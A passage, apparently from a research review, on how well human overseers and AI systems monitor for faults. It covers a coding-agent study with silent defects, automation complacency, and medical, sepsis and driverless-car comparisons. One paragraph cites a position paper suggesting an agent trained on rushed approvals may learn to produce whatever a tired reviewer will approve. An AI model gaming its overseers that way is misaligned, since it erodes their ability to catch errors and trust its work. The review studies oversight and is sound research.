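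The theta response may have weakened because people were monitoring less closely, or because they had become used to the task and needed less effort, a possibility the researchers raise. Detection did not fall along with the signal, so a falling signal is poor evidence that a supervisor has begun to miss things. The recordings also can't show what the signal looks like during a miss, because the researchers analysed only the choices that participants had judged correctly.

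### Checking a coding agent's work

In the simulator study, people judged every choice the machine made, but people who oversee AI agents usually have to decide for themselves whether something deserves a closer look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied that situation in *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026).

They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. Several described something close to complacency. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Some had skipped checks deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they had skipped them, for example when an article cited by an AI turned out not to exist.

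In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, the code contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect, so it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

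Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. Nearly every participant looked for problems in some way, and the researchers used logs and video to trace where each attempt stopped.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
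| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed it | 28 |

One task was to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Most participants who missed a defect like this were active but had not thought of the test that would expose it.

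In 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would learn very little by asking overseers whether they are sure. Time was more informative, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The researchers also recorded gaze and heart activity, but neither reliably distinguished fixed defects from missed ones, which is another reason to doubt that employers can use body sensors to tell who is paying attention.

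Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore people's trust, and call the evidence suggestive.

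Even that may be generous. If the extra care had simply worn off, participants should have returned to their usual rate, which was 39% for silent defects that came before the visible failure in each round. The 9% rate is far below that, so something other than fading care probably contributed. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, which varied greatly, with success rates from 8% to 75%. But the 11 cases came from only six people, too few to show how quickly care fades.

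### The skills a supervisor loses

People who supervise automation instead of doing the work themselves tend to lose track of what it is doing, notice its failures late and struggle to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Bainbridge described designers who automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but still leave those operators the tasks they could not automate. These tasks are usually watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Physical skills fade without practice, so an operator who once ran the plant smoothly but has since only watched it may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the overcorrection. Takeovers also happen when something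 is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act at once in an emergency does not have that time.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier for people than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research as evidence that nobody can watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, and concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails, and an operator won't watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

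Both critics and defenders of human monitoring can use this argument. The critics can cite Bainbridge, who agreed that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster and weighs more factors, and can judge only whether those decisions seem acceptable. The defenders can point to a warning that automatic control may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. The half-hour limit also overstates what the experiments found, because Mackworth's observers got worse after half an hour but continued to detect signals.

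*Ironies of Automation* argues from existing research, and Bainbridge did not measure how quickly supervisors lose their skills. The paper reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

Mitchell and colleagues extended the argument to AI agents in August 2026, in a position paper with the thesis that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent does work that its user used to do, so the user gets less practice. It produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. It also keeps asking for permission, until the user approves requests without reading them. If developers then treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train the next version on them, the agent may learn to produce whatever a tired person will approve. Mitchell and colleagues infer this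 last possibility from how developers train such systems.

Their evidence for the rest includes studies of skill loss among people who use automation, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and an early EEG study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay study is weak support because it measured brain connectivity during writing, not whether people miss errors when they oversee an agent.

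The coding experiment is a small test of the thesis. If using agents weakens people's ability to oversee them, frequent users should miss more defects. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with agents and fixing silent defects. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only 36 participants and relied on their descriptions of their own habits. Skill may also take years to fade.

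Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This answer is reasonable, but it is a prediction that only studies following the same overseers over time could confirm.

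### Whether training, rotation and better interfaces help

A common reply to this evidence is that organisations use human monitors badly, and training, rotation and better interfaces can restore oversight. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree. They want users to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and agents to present related actions together for review. They want employers to enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Many of these ideas come from earlier research and a few are new. Mitchell and colleagues do not test any of them, and they note early evidence that users may dislike designs that make them rely on AI less.

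Breaks and feedback have the best experimental support as remedies for the decrement. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove it. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement. An employer could copy that cheaply by rotating staff often.

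Breaks restore attention, but a rested programmer may still not think to test for refunds. Catching failures like those in the coding study takes expertise and practice. Participants in that study saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent, and they were more likely to recognise a defect when they saw evidence of it. The improvement is encouraging, but everyone received the feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice.

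To remedy lost skill, Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, training them on simulators. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge also pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators so rarely practise on the actual process. The cost of this training reduces the savings that justified the automation.

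These remedies for lost skill are plausible, but neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues report a trial that followed supervisors long enough to show whether the skill survives. The reply is still mostly a proposal when it comes to expertise over a career, although it is well supported for attention over a few hours.

### Short sessions, frequent faults and low stakes

The longest of these sessions lasted about two hours. A control-room shift is several times as long, and the loss of skill that worries Bainbridge and Mitchell and colleagues would take months or years. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about tired attention but very little about loss of skill.

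Faults were also far more common than in most real systems. The aircraft simulator was wrong 40% of the time, and a third of the coding tasks contained a silent defect. Even studies of supposedly rare signals tend to include many of them. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, for example, 56 people looked for images that stayed on the screen slightly too long. These made up 10 to 20% of the total, and detection still declined with time.

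People probably miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), which Cain cites in slides on searching bags for threats, people missed more than 40% of the targets when only 2% of the bags contained one. When the same targets were more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. This fits the rule that the best threshold for raising an alarm rises as problems become rarer. An experiment with frequent faults therefore makes human monitors look better than they would be at a base rate of one in 1,000.

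Nearly all the participants watched the display that the experimenter gave them. Nobody could telephone a colleague or walk over to the machine. The experiments therefore test people as operators at a dashboard and provide little evidence about an external monitor with separate information. The faults also had clear right answers, unlike the unfair decisions that human overseers were asked to correct in other experiments.

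Low stakes may push the results in the other direction, since missing a double jump or a defect in a practice program had no consequences outside the experiment. One participant in the coding study said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more. A professional accountable for the result might well do better. But Mackworth's observers did no better when he urged them to be attentive, so trying harder may not be enough.

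## Direct comparisons of AI and human monitors

An organisation choosing between people and software needs to know how they perform on the same cases. Most such comparisons come from medicine, where expert panels or later diagnoses can establish the correct answer.

### How the heart study reached its verdicts

The recordings in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* came from American patients who wore a monitor between 2016 and 2019. The 167 technicians had already analysed all 14,606 recordings as part of their jobs, with help from older software. The researchers later ran DeepRhythmAI on the same raw signals. The model combines several neural networks, some of which process a long stretch of the recording while others process its fine detail. Its developers had trained it on other recordings.

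The 211,010 days of heartbeat recordings were too much to check by hand, so a script took a sample. It searched randomly chosen recordings for rhythms that the model, the technicians or both had labelled, and cut out 34-second strips, with at most one strip per method and type of rhythm from each patient. It stopped at 500 strips for each of the five dangerous rhythms and 250 for each of the less serious ones, or when it ran out of recordings.

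Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, then labelled the strips beat by beat. Each expert worked alone before the panel settled any disagreements, and none knew how the script had chosen the strips. In a commentary on *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, four of the researchers put the panels' total working time at more than 1,500 hours.

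This is a careful way to produce a ground truth. The strips may have favoured the model because they showed heartbeat positions it had marked, though without its labels. The older software had marked nearly all the same positions, so any advantage was probably small.

A bigger weakness is that the sample left out any rhythm that both methods missed. The technicians missed a fifth of the known cases, so they were a poor check on the model. If the two fail independently, the model's true miss rate would be about 1.7% instead of the reported 1.4%. If they tend to fail on the same patients, the model's rate could be much higher. The technicians' miss rate would rise too, so the model would still miss fewer cases than they did.

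### Which measures support "surpass"

| Measure, for dangerous rhythms | AI model | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 patient-days | 12 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.1% | 98.4% |

The model was clearly better than the technicians at avoiding misses, but it raised more false alarms, about one for every six recordings compared with the technicians' one for every 14.

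The model and the technicians had almost equal overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, but accuracy is a poor measure when problems are rare. About 95.5% of the checks involved no dangerous rhythm, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be about 95.5% accurate. Their F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, were also close (82.7% for the model and 81.5% for the technicians). However, F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few cardiologists would accept.

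The model's advantage also varied with the heart rhythm. The model most clearly surpassed the technicians on supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers. It detected 97% of the long episodes, compared with the technicians' 63%, and its alarms were at least as likely to be real. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the technicians already detected about 90%, so the model had less room to improve. For long episodes of ventricular tachycardia, the model's extra detections came with the many false alarms described earlier.

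The study found that technicians missed a diagnosis 14 or 17 times as often as the model, depending on how misses are counted. The higher figure comes from a more lenient count, which doesn't treat mistaking one dangerous rhythm for another as a miss, because a physician would have seen the episode anyway. Under that count, misses fall to 2.3 per 1,000 patients for the model and 39.4 for the technicians. The false-alarm figures of 12 and 5 also use the lenient count.

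The gap seemed to widen in longer recordings. Technicians were about 8 times as likely as the model to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more. The researchers suggest that time pressure and overload contributed, which would fit the laboratory evidence on attention. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, and the technicians' older software may explain part of the gap.

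The title of Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings* is broader than the study can support. The study compared AI with technicians, and according to the text, the researchers did not set out to show that AI matches cardiologists. Their design could not have shown that the model outperformed the cardiologists on the panels, because the panels' verdicts were the ground truth.

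Another study compared a neural network with individual cardiologists, using a committee's verdict as the reference. The network's F1 score was 0.837 and the average cardiologist's was 0.780. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2026) treats this as evidence of cardiologist-level performance under study conditions, but not as proof of superiority in routine practice.

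### The manufacturer and the physician

Medicalgorithmics, the model's manufacturer, describes its performance as "independently proven" by the heart study on its product page, *DRAI (DeepRhythmAI)*. That is only partly true. Medicalgorithmics supplied the technology, curated the data and provided statistical analyses. Its current and former employees wrote the script that chose the strips, and the company paid consulting fees to Linda Johnson, who led the study. It also stores the data, which nobody with a commercial interest can access, so rivals cannot use the data to check the result.

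However, the steering group had no company employees, and the panels judged the strips without knowing either method's results. The company's involvement is therefore a better reason to want a second, independent study than to reject this one.

The comparison also ends before physicians review the episodes the model selects, so it does not measure how well they separate real episodes from false alarms. The researchers argue in a commentary that false alarms are generally not dangerous because the cardiologist can correct them. That assumes physicians will reject the false alarms and keep the real episodes, even for ventricular tachycardia, where most of the alarms are false.

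Software could take over some of that sorting. False alarms are an even worse problem with implanted heart monitors, making up between 46% and 86% of their alarms in published studies. Crespin, Rosier and colleagues (2024), in *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, tested a program that rechecks those alarms. Among recordings clear enough to judge, it dismissed 215 of 283 false alarms and kept 509 of 516 real ones, which raised the share of alarms that were real from 65% to 88%. Several of the researchers work for the program's maker. The program cannot recover anything the implanted device missed, because it checks only episodes that set off an alarm.

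### Breast screening with AI and radiologists

Breast screening has a ground truth that the heart study lacked. If the AI and the radiologists all miss a cancer on a scan, doctors may still diagnose it as an interval cancer, which is one found after a clear scan and before the next screening round. Interval cancers can therefore reveal shared mistakes.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI-supported group, software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

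Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 under a headline announcing fewer missed cancers, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. The trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did so narrowly, with an upper limit of 18%.

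Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and AI-supported screening raised it mostly by finding more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. In groups of about 53,000, that means roughly 75 extra cancers detected, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't show how many there were of each.

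MASAI is strong evidence for AI as part of a screening service, but it did not test AI alone, since a radiologist read every scan. Screening is also done in batches, so a radiologist can read a scan the next morning, go back to it, or ask a colleague. Continuous monitoring can require someone to notice a sudden change at 3 a.m. in a signal that has been normal for weeks, or to take over a process that is already going wrong. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether AI would improve continuous monitoring.

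### Breast screening with less human reading

A Spanish trial went further and had no human read the scans that AI classed as low risk. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) puts these at about two-thirds of all scans. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the service called back 14.8% more women for further tests, and the trial could not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to that of standard screening.

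The best evidence on AI reading alone is mixed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because the long follow-up counts cancers that may have been barely visible, or absent, at the time of the scan. The AI's false-alarm rate was slightly higher, at 5.7% compared with 4.8%. By the formula given earlier, d′ was about 1.7 for the AI and 1.5 for the reader, so the AI was a little better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but some of its extra detections came from a lower threshold.

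Screening in Britain and Sweden normally uses two readers, however, who are harder to beat than one. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, close enough to count as non-inferior. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled nine studies of AI alone and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, which they consider well short of what two readers and an arbitrator achieve.

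Ciurescu and colleagues' more useful finding is how much the results varied. They compared systems by the probability that the AI would score a randomly chosen scan with cancer higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The average across 14 studies was 0.89, but they estimated that a new screening programme could see anything from 0.73 to 0.96. In one of the studies, the AI scored 0.83 and the radiologists reading the same scans scored 0.93. So even if AI outperforms radiologists in general, a particular system may not outperform a programme's own radiologists. The researchers found no measurable improvement between 2019 and 2025, and concluded that a programme should test a system on its own patients before using it.

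### Whether a person improves a better machine

In breast screening, people who check an AI's work can make the result worse, as the critics predict in their second premise. In a study of 50,000 British women, which the Institut national du cancer also summarises, AI replaced the second of two human readers, and 22 readers decided the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. They dismissed some of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it in some cases where it had been right and the woman later developed cancer. Overall, the arrangement was still about as accurate as two human readers and took less work. A physician sorting the heart model's alarms could also dismiss both false alarms and correct ones.

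The main evidence for the premise has been a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, which Emanuel and his co-authors cite. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) converted each result into standard deviations to average across tasks. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, but better than the person by 0.46 when the person was better alone.

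*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall loss when it counted only the experiments from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the loss would not last. People might have been learning to work with AI, or the AI might have become easier to work with.

The latest results do not support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their new collection of 420 papers barely overlaps with the old one. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples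 of that work. Even so, the finding is hard to dismiss because two very different collections of papers agree on it.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to monitoring. The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models, which would include many systems for detecting faults in machinery. Its baseline is also a little high, because it compares each combination with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher in that experiment, and the higher score is sometimes partly due to luck.

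The most important limitation of these experiments is that in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so a weaker judge could overrule a better one. That cannot happen when an alarm from either monitor is enough to prompt action. The two reviews are good evidence against giving a less accurate person the final decision on each case, but much weaker evidence about whether to have a second, independent monitor.

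Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance.

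### Fake reviews and photographs of birds

An experiment outside medicine, reported in a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, shows how much the result depends on the person. Some participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and others from the same pool had to identify birds in photographs. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks. Unlike a diagnosis from a heart recording, the correct answers did not depend on expert opinion.

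| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The people judging reviews did little better than chance, and adding them to the AI lowered accuracy by four percentage points. In bird identification, people and the AI together scored nine points higher than the people alone and 17 points higher than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

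A rough calculation supports this. If the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one of the two would be right about 88% of the time on reviews and 95% on birds. The bird-watchers came close to that limit, at 90%. The people judging reviews reached only 69%, so they often chose the wrong answer when a correct one was available. An employer can therefore treat a person's ability to do the task unaided as a fair guide to whether that person should be allowed to overrule the AI.

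Combining human and AI answers can avoid having to choose between them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. Of these comparisons, this study best supports keeping people involved when AI is good. But it used written cases with several opinions on each, and few control rooms could get several opinions on every alarm.

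*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a small randomised study of live consultations with simulated patients, found no significant difference in correct diagnoses between physicians with AI help and the AI alone. The odds of a correct diagnosis could have been anywhere from less than half as high with the physician to more than three times as high, so the study doesn't show whether adding a physician helps or hurts.

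### Faults that the tests did not contain

A comparison tests monitors only on the problems in its sample. The heart study used one manufacturer's recorder with electrodes in one arrangement, and its researchers warn that the model might perform differently on other signals. In the British breast-screening study, researchers tested the system on stored mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the alarm threshold. They concluded that the system's performance would need continuous monitoring in any service that used it.

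*Confirmation bias* reports one of the few direct tests of how people and AI handle unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues used three difficult tasks with cases unlike those in the AI's training data, and people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. This result counts against the plausible expectation, often held by defenders of human monitoring, that people will do better than machines on such cases. However, the people in the study worked with the AI on a fixed set of cases and had no separate source of information that might have shown them that something had changed.

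These comparisons are even less informative about failures of the monitor itself. The heart study included strips that noise or a faulty electrode had made unreadable, so it tested whether the model could recognise a bad signal. It did not test what would happen if the software skipped a day of data, or if someone filed a recording under the wrong patient's name. In that last case, the model could score perfectly against a panel of cardiologists even though the service sent its report to the wrong patient's doctor. A technician who knew the patient's age and symptoms might notice that the recording didn't fit. The study counted the rhythms that technicians missed, but it could not count any mistakes of this kind that they caught.

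## Records and incident reports from monitoring in use

The records of a working service might show that someone filed a recording under the wrong patient's name, which a comparison of detectors won't show. Some services count every alarm or every mile, so outsiders can calculate how often their monitors fail. An incident report describes a single event in far more detail but doesn't give a failure rate. With both, it helps to ask who was monitoring, whether they had information the system lacked, what they noticed and what they could do about it.

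### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It causes a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its early symptoms are vague and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want an automatic alarm. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-record software covers about half of American patients, released a model that uses a patient's medical record to score their risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Their doctors and nurses had the same record and could also examine the patient.

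The best-known test of the model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Its d′ was about 0.5 by the formula given earlier, compared with 4.3 for the heart model, although predicting an illness is harder than recognising one in a recording.

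Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, so staff had to deal with about 38 flagged stays for each patient the alarm might have helped.

Researchers at Michigan later found a likely reason. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, which would be 50% by chance. Among 77,000 patients, the figure was 87% when they counted every score during a stay. It fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs in the record, such as tests and antibiotics, that a doctor already suspected sepsis. If so, much of its apparent accuracy depended on the judgment of the doctors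 it was supposed to warn, which made it a poor external monitor of their work.

### Newer sepsis models

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. They ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, and the second did better at every site. To compare sites fairly, they set each threshold so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

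Two other groups ran the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it untuned at three hospitals near Boston. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a tuned copy at nine hospitals.

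| Evaluation | Version | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | First | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, tuned | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, untuned | 62% | 15% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, tuned | 82% | 11% |

The second version is better. At Michigan its d′ was about 1.2, more than twice the first version's, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. It also gave useful early warning. In the cases it caught, the typical alert came before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with a lead that ranged from 1.4 hours at one health system to 7.1 hours at another.

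The table understates the burden on staff because it counts each stay once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise many alarms for one patient. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. They recommended muting repeat alerts for a time. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell from 62% to 53%, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alarms that would have been correct.

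These studies have the same limitation as the heart study. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so they would not have counted a case that nobody recognised or treated. The count also depends on how sepsis is defined. In the same 198,494 hospital visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under one standard definition and 2,366 under another.

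The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and without those results, so any early warning had to come from staff looking at the patient.

### Who answers the alarm

An alarm helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. At one health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment published in October 2026. Staff at five hospitals that used a rival system, TREWS, entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases. Its developers had worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, but it was also more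 accurate than the Epic model, so the better response can't be credited to the collaboration alone.

Bayesian Health now sells TREWS commercially and received FDA clearance for its sepsis software on 30 April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Cleveland Clinic (2025), a customer, reported a tenfold drop in false alerts and 46% more cases identified in a press release announcing that it would extend the company's system to more hospitals.

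Another system, COMPOSER, sends its alerts to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. It marks a case as indeterminate when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in two emergency departments in San Diego. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and in more than half of cases nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately.

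Boussina and colleagues estimate that COMPOSER reduced deaths among sepsis patients by 17%, which would mean 22 lives saved in five months. The death rate fell from 10.3% before the system was introduced to 9.5% afterwards, but most of the claimed benefit comes from a statistical model's prediction that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without it. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison group from the same period.

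A randomised trial of 598 patients gives stronger evidence that the response to an alarm matters. It used Epic's first model, which had performed very badly at Michigan. In one emergency department, the alarm for some patients went to a pharmacist as well as the treating clinicians. Those patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent an average of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The figures come from *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine studies of AI in live use. A weak detector can apparently help if its alarm reaches someone whose job is to respond, though the trial was small and should be repeated.

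The same review describes a programme at 19 hospitals in which nurses working remotely checked the scores of a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Among patients who triggered an alert, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet introduced the programme. This study was not randomised, and neither were most of the others that found fewer deaths. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends as much on who receives an alert and what they do with it as on the model's accuracy.

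### Driverless taxis

Sepsis alarms leave clinicians in charge, whereas Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi service, has removed the driver. By September its cars had driven 270 million miles without one. Compared with human drivers, they had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Waymo (2026) estimates that it has prevented 841 injury crashes in all.

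Waymo's safety page covers the first 220 million miles, up to March 2026. It lists 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 47 fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 50 for human drivers. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

These are the company's own calculations, but independent researchers reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' rate in the same places. The institute judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated cars met that standard, so the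 results depend heavily on what counts as a crash.

This is strong evidence that the software drives more safely than the average person. It is weaker evidence about human monitoring, because the comparison is with human drivers, not with people who supervise the software. A safety driver might have prevented some of the remaining crashes. But there were only about three serious-injury crashes in 220 million miles, which is one for about every 1,800 working years of driving, assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour. Nobody could stay alert for such a rare event, and a city could probably save more lives by spending the wages on something else.

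People still monitor the service from elsewhere. Waymo's remote staff can advise the software when it cannot determine how to proceed, for instance at a blocked road, but the software continues to drive. The staff rely largely on data from the car's own sensors, so they may not notice something the sensors missed. Regulators are slower but have other sources. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes, and Waymo updates its figures on the same schedule as those reports. Police officers, insurers and injured pedestrians can also report things that never appeared in the car's data.

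### The Tempe crash

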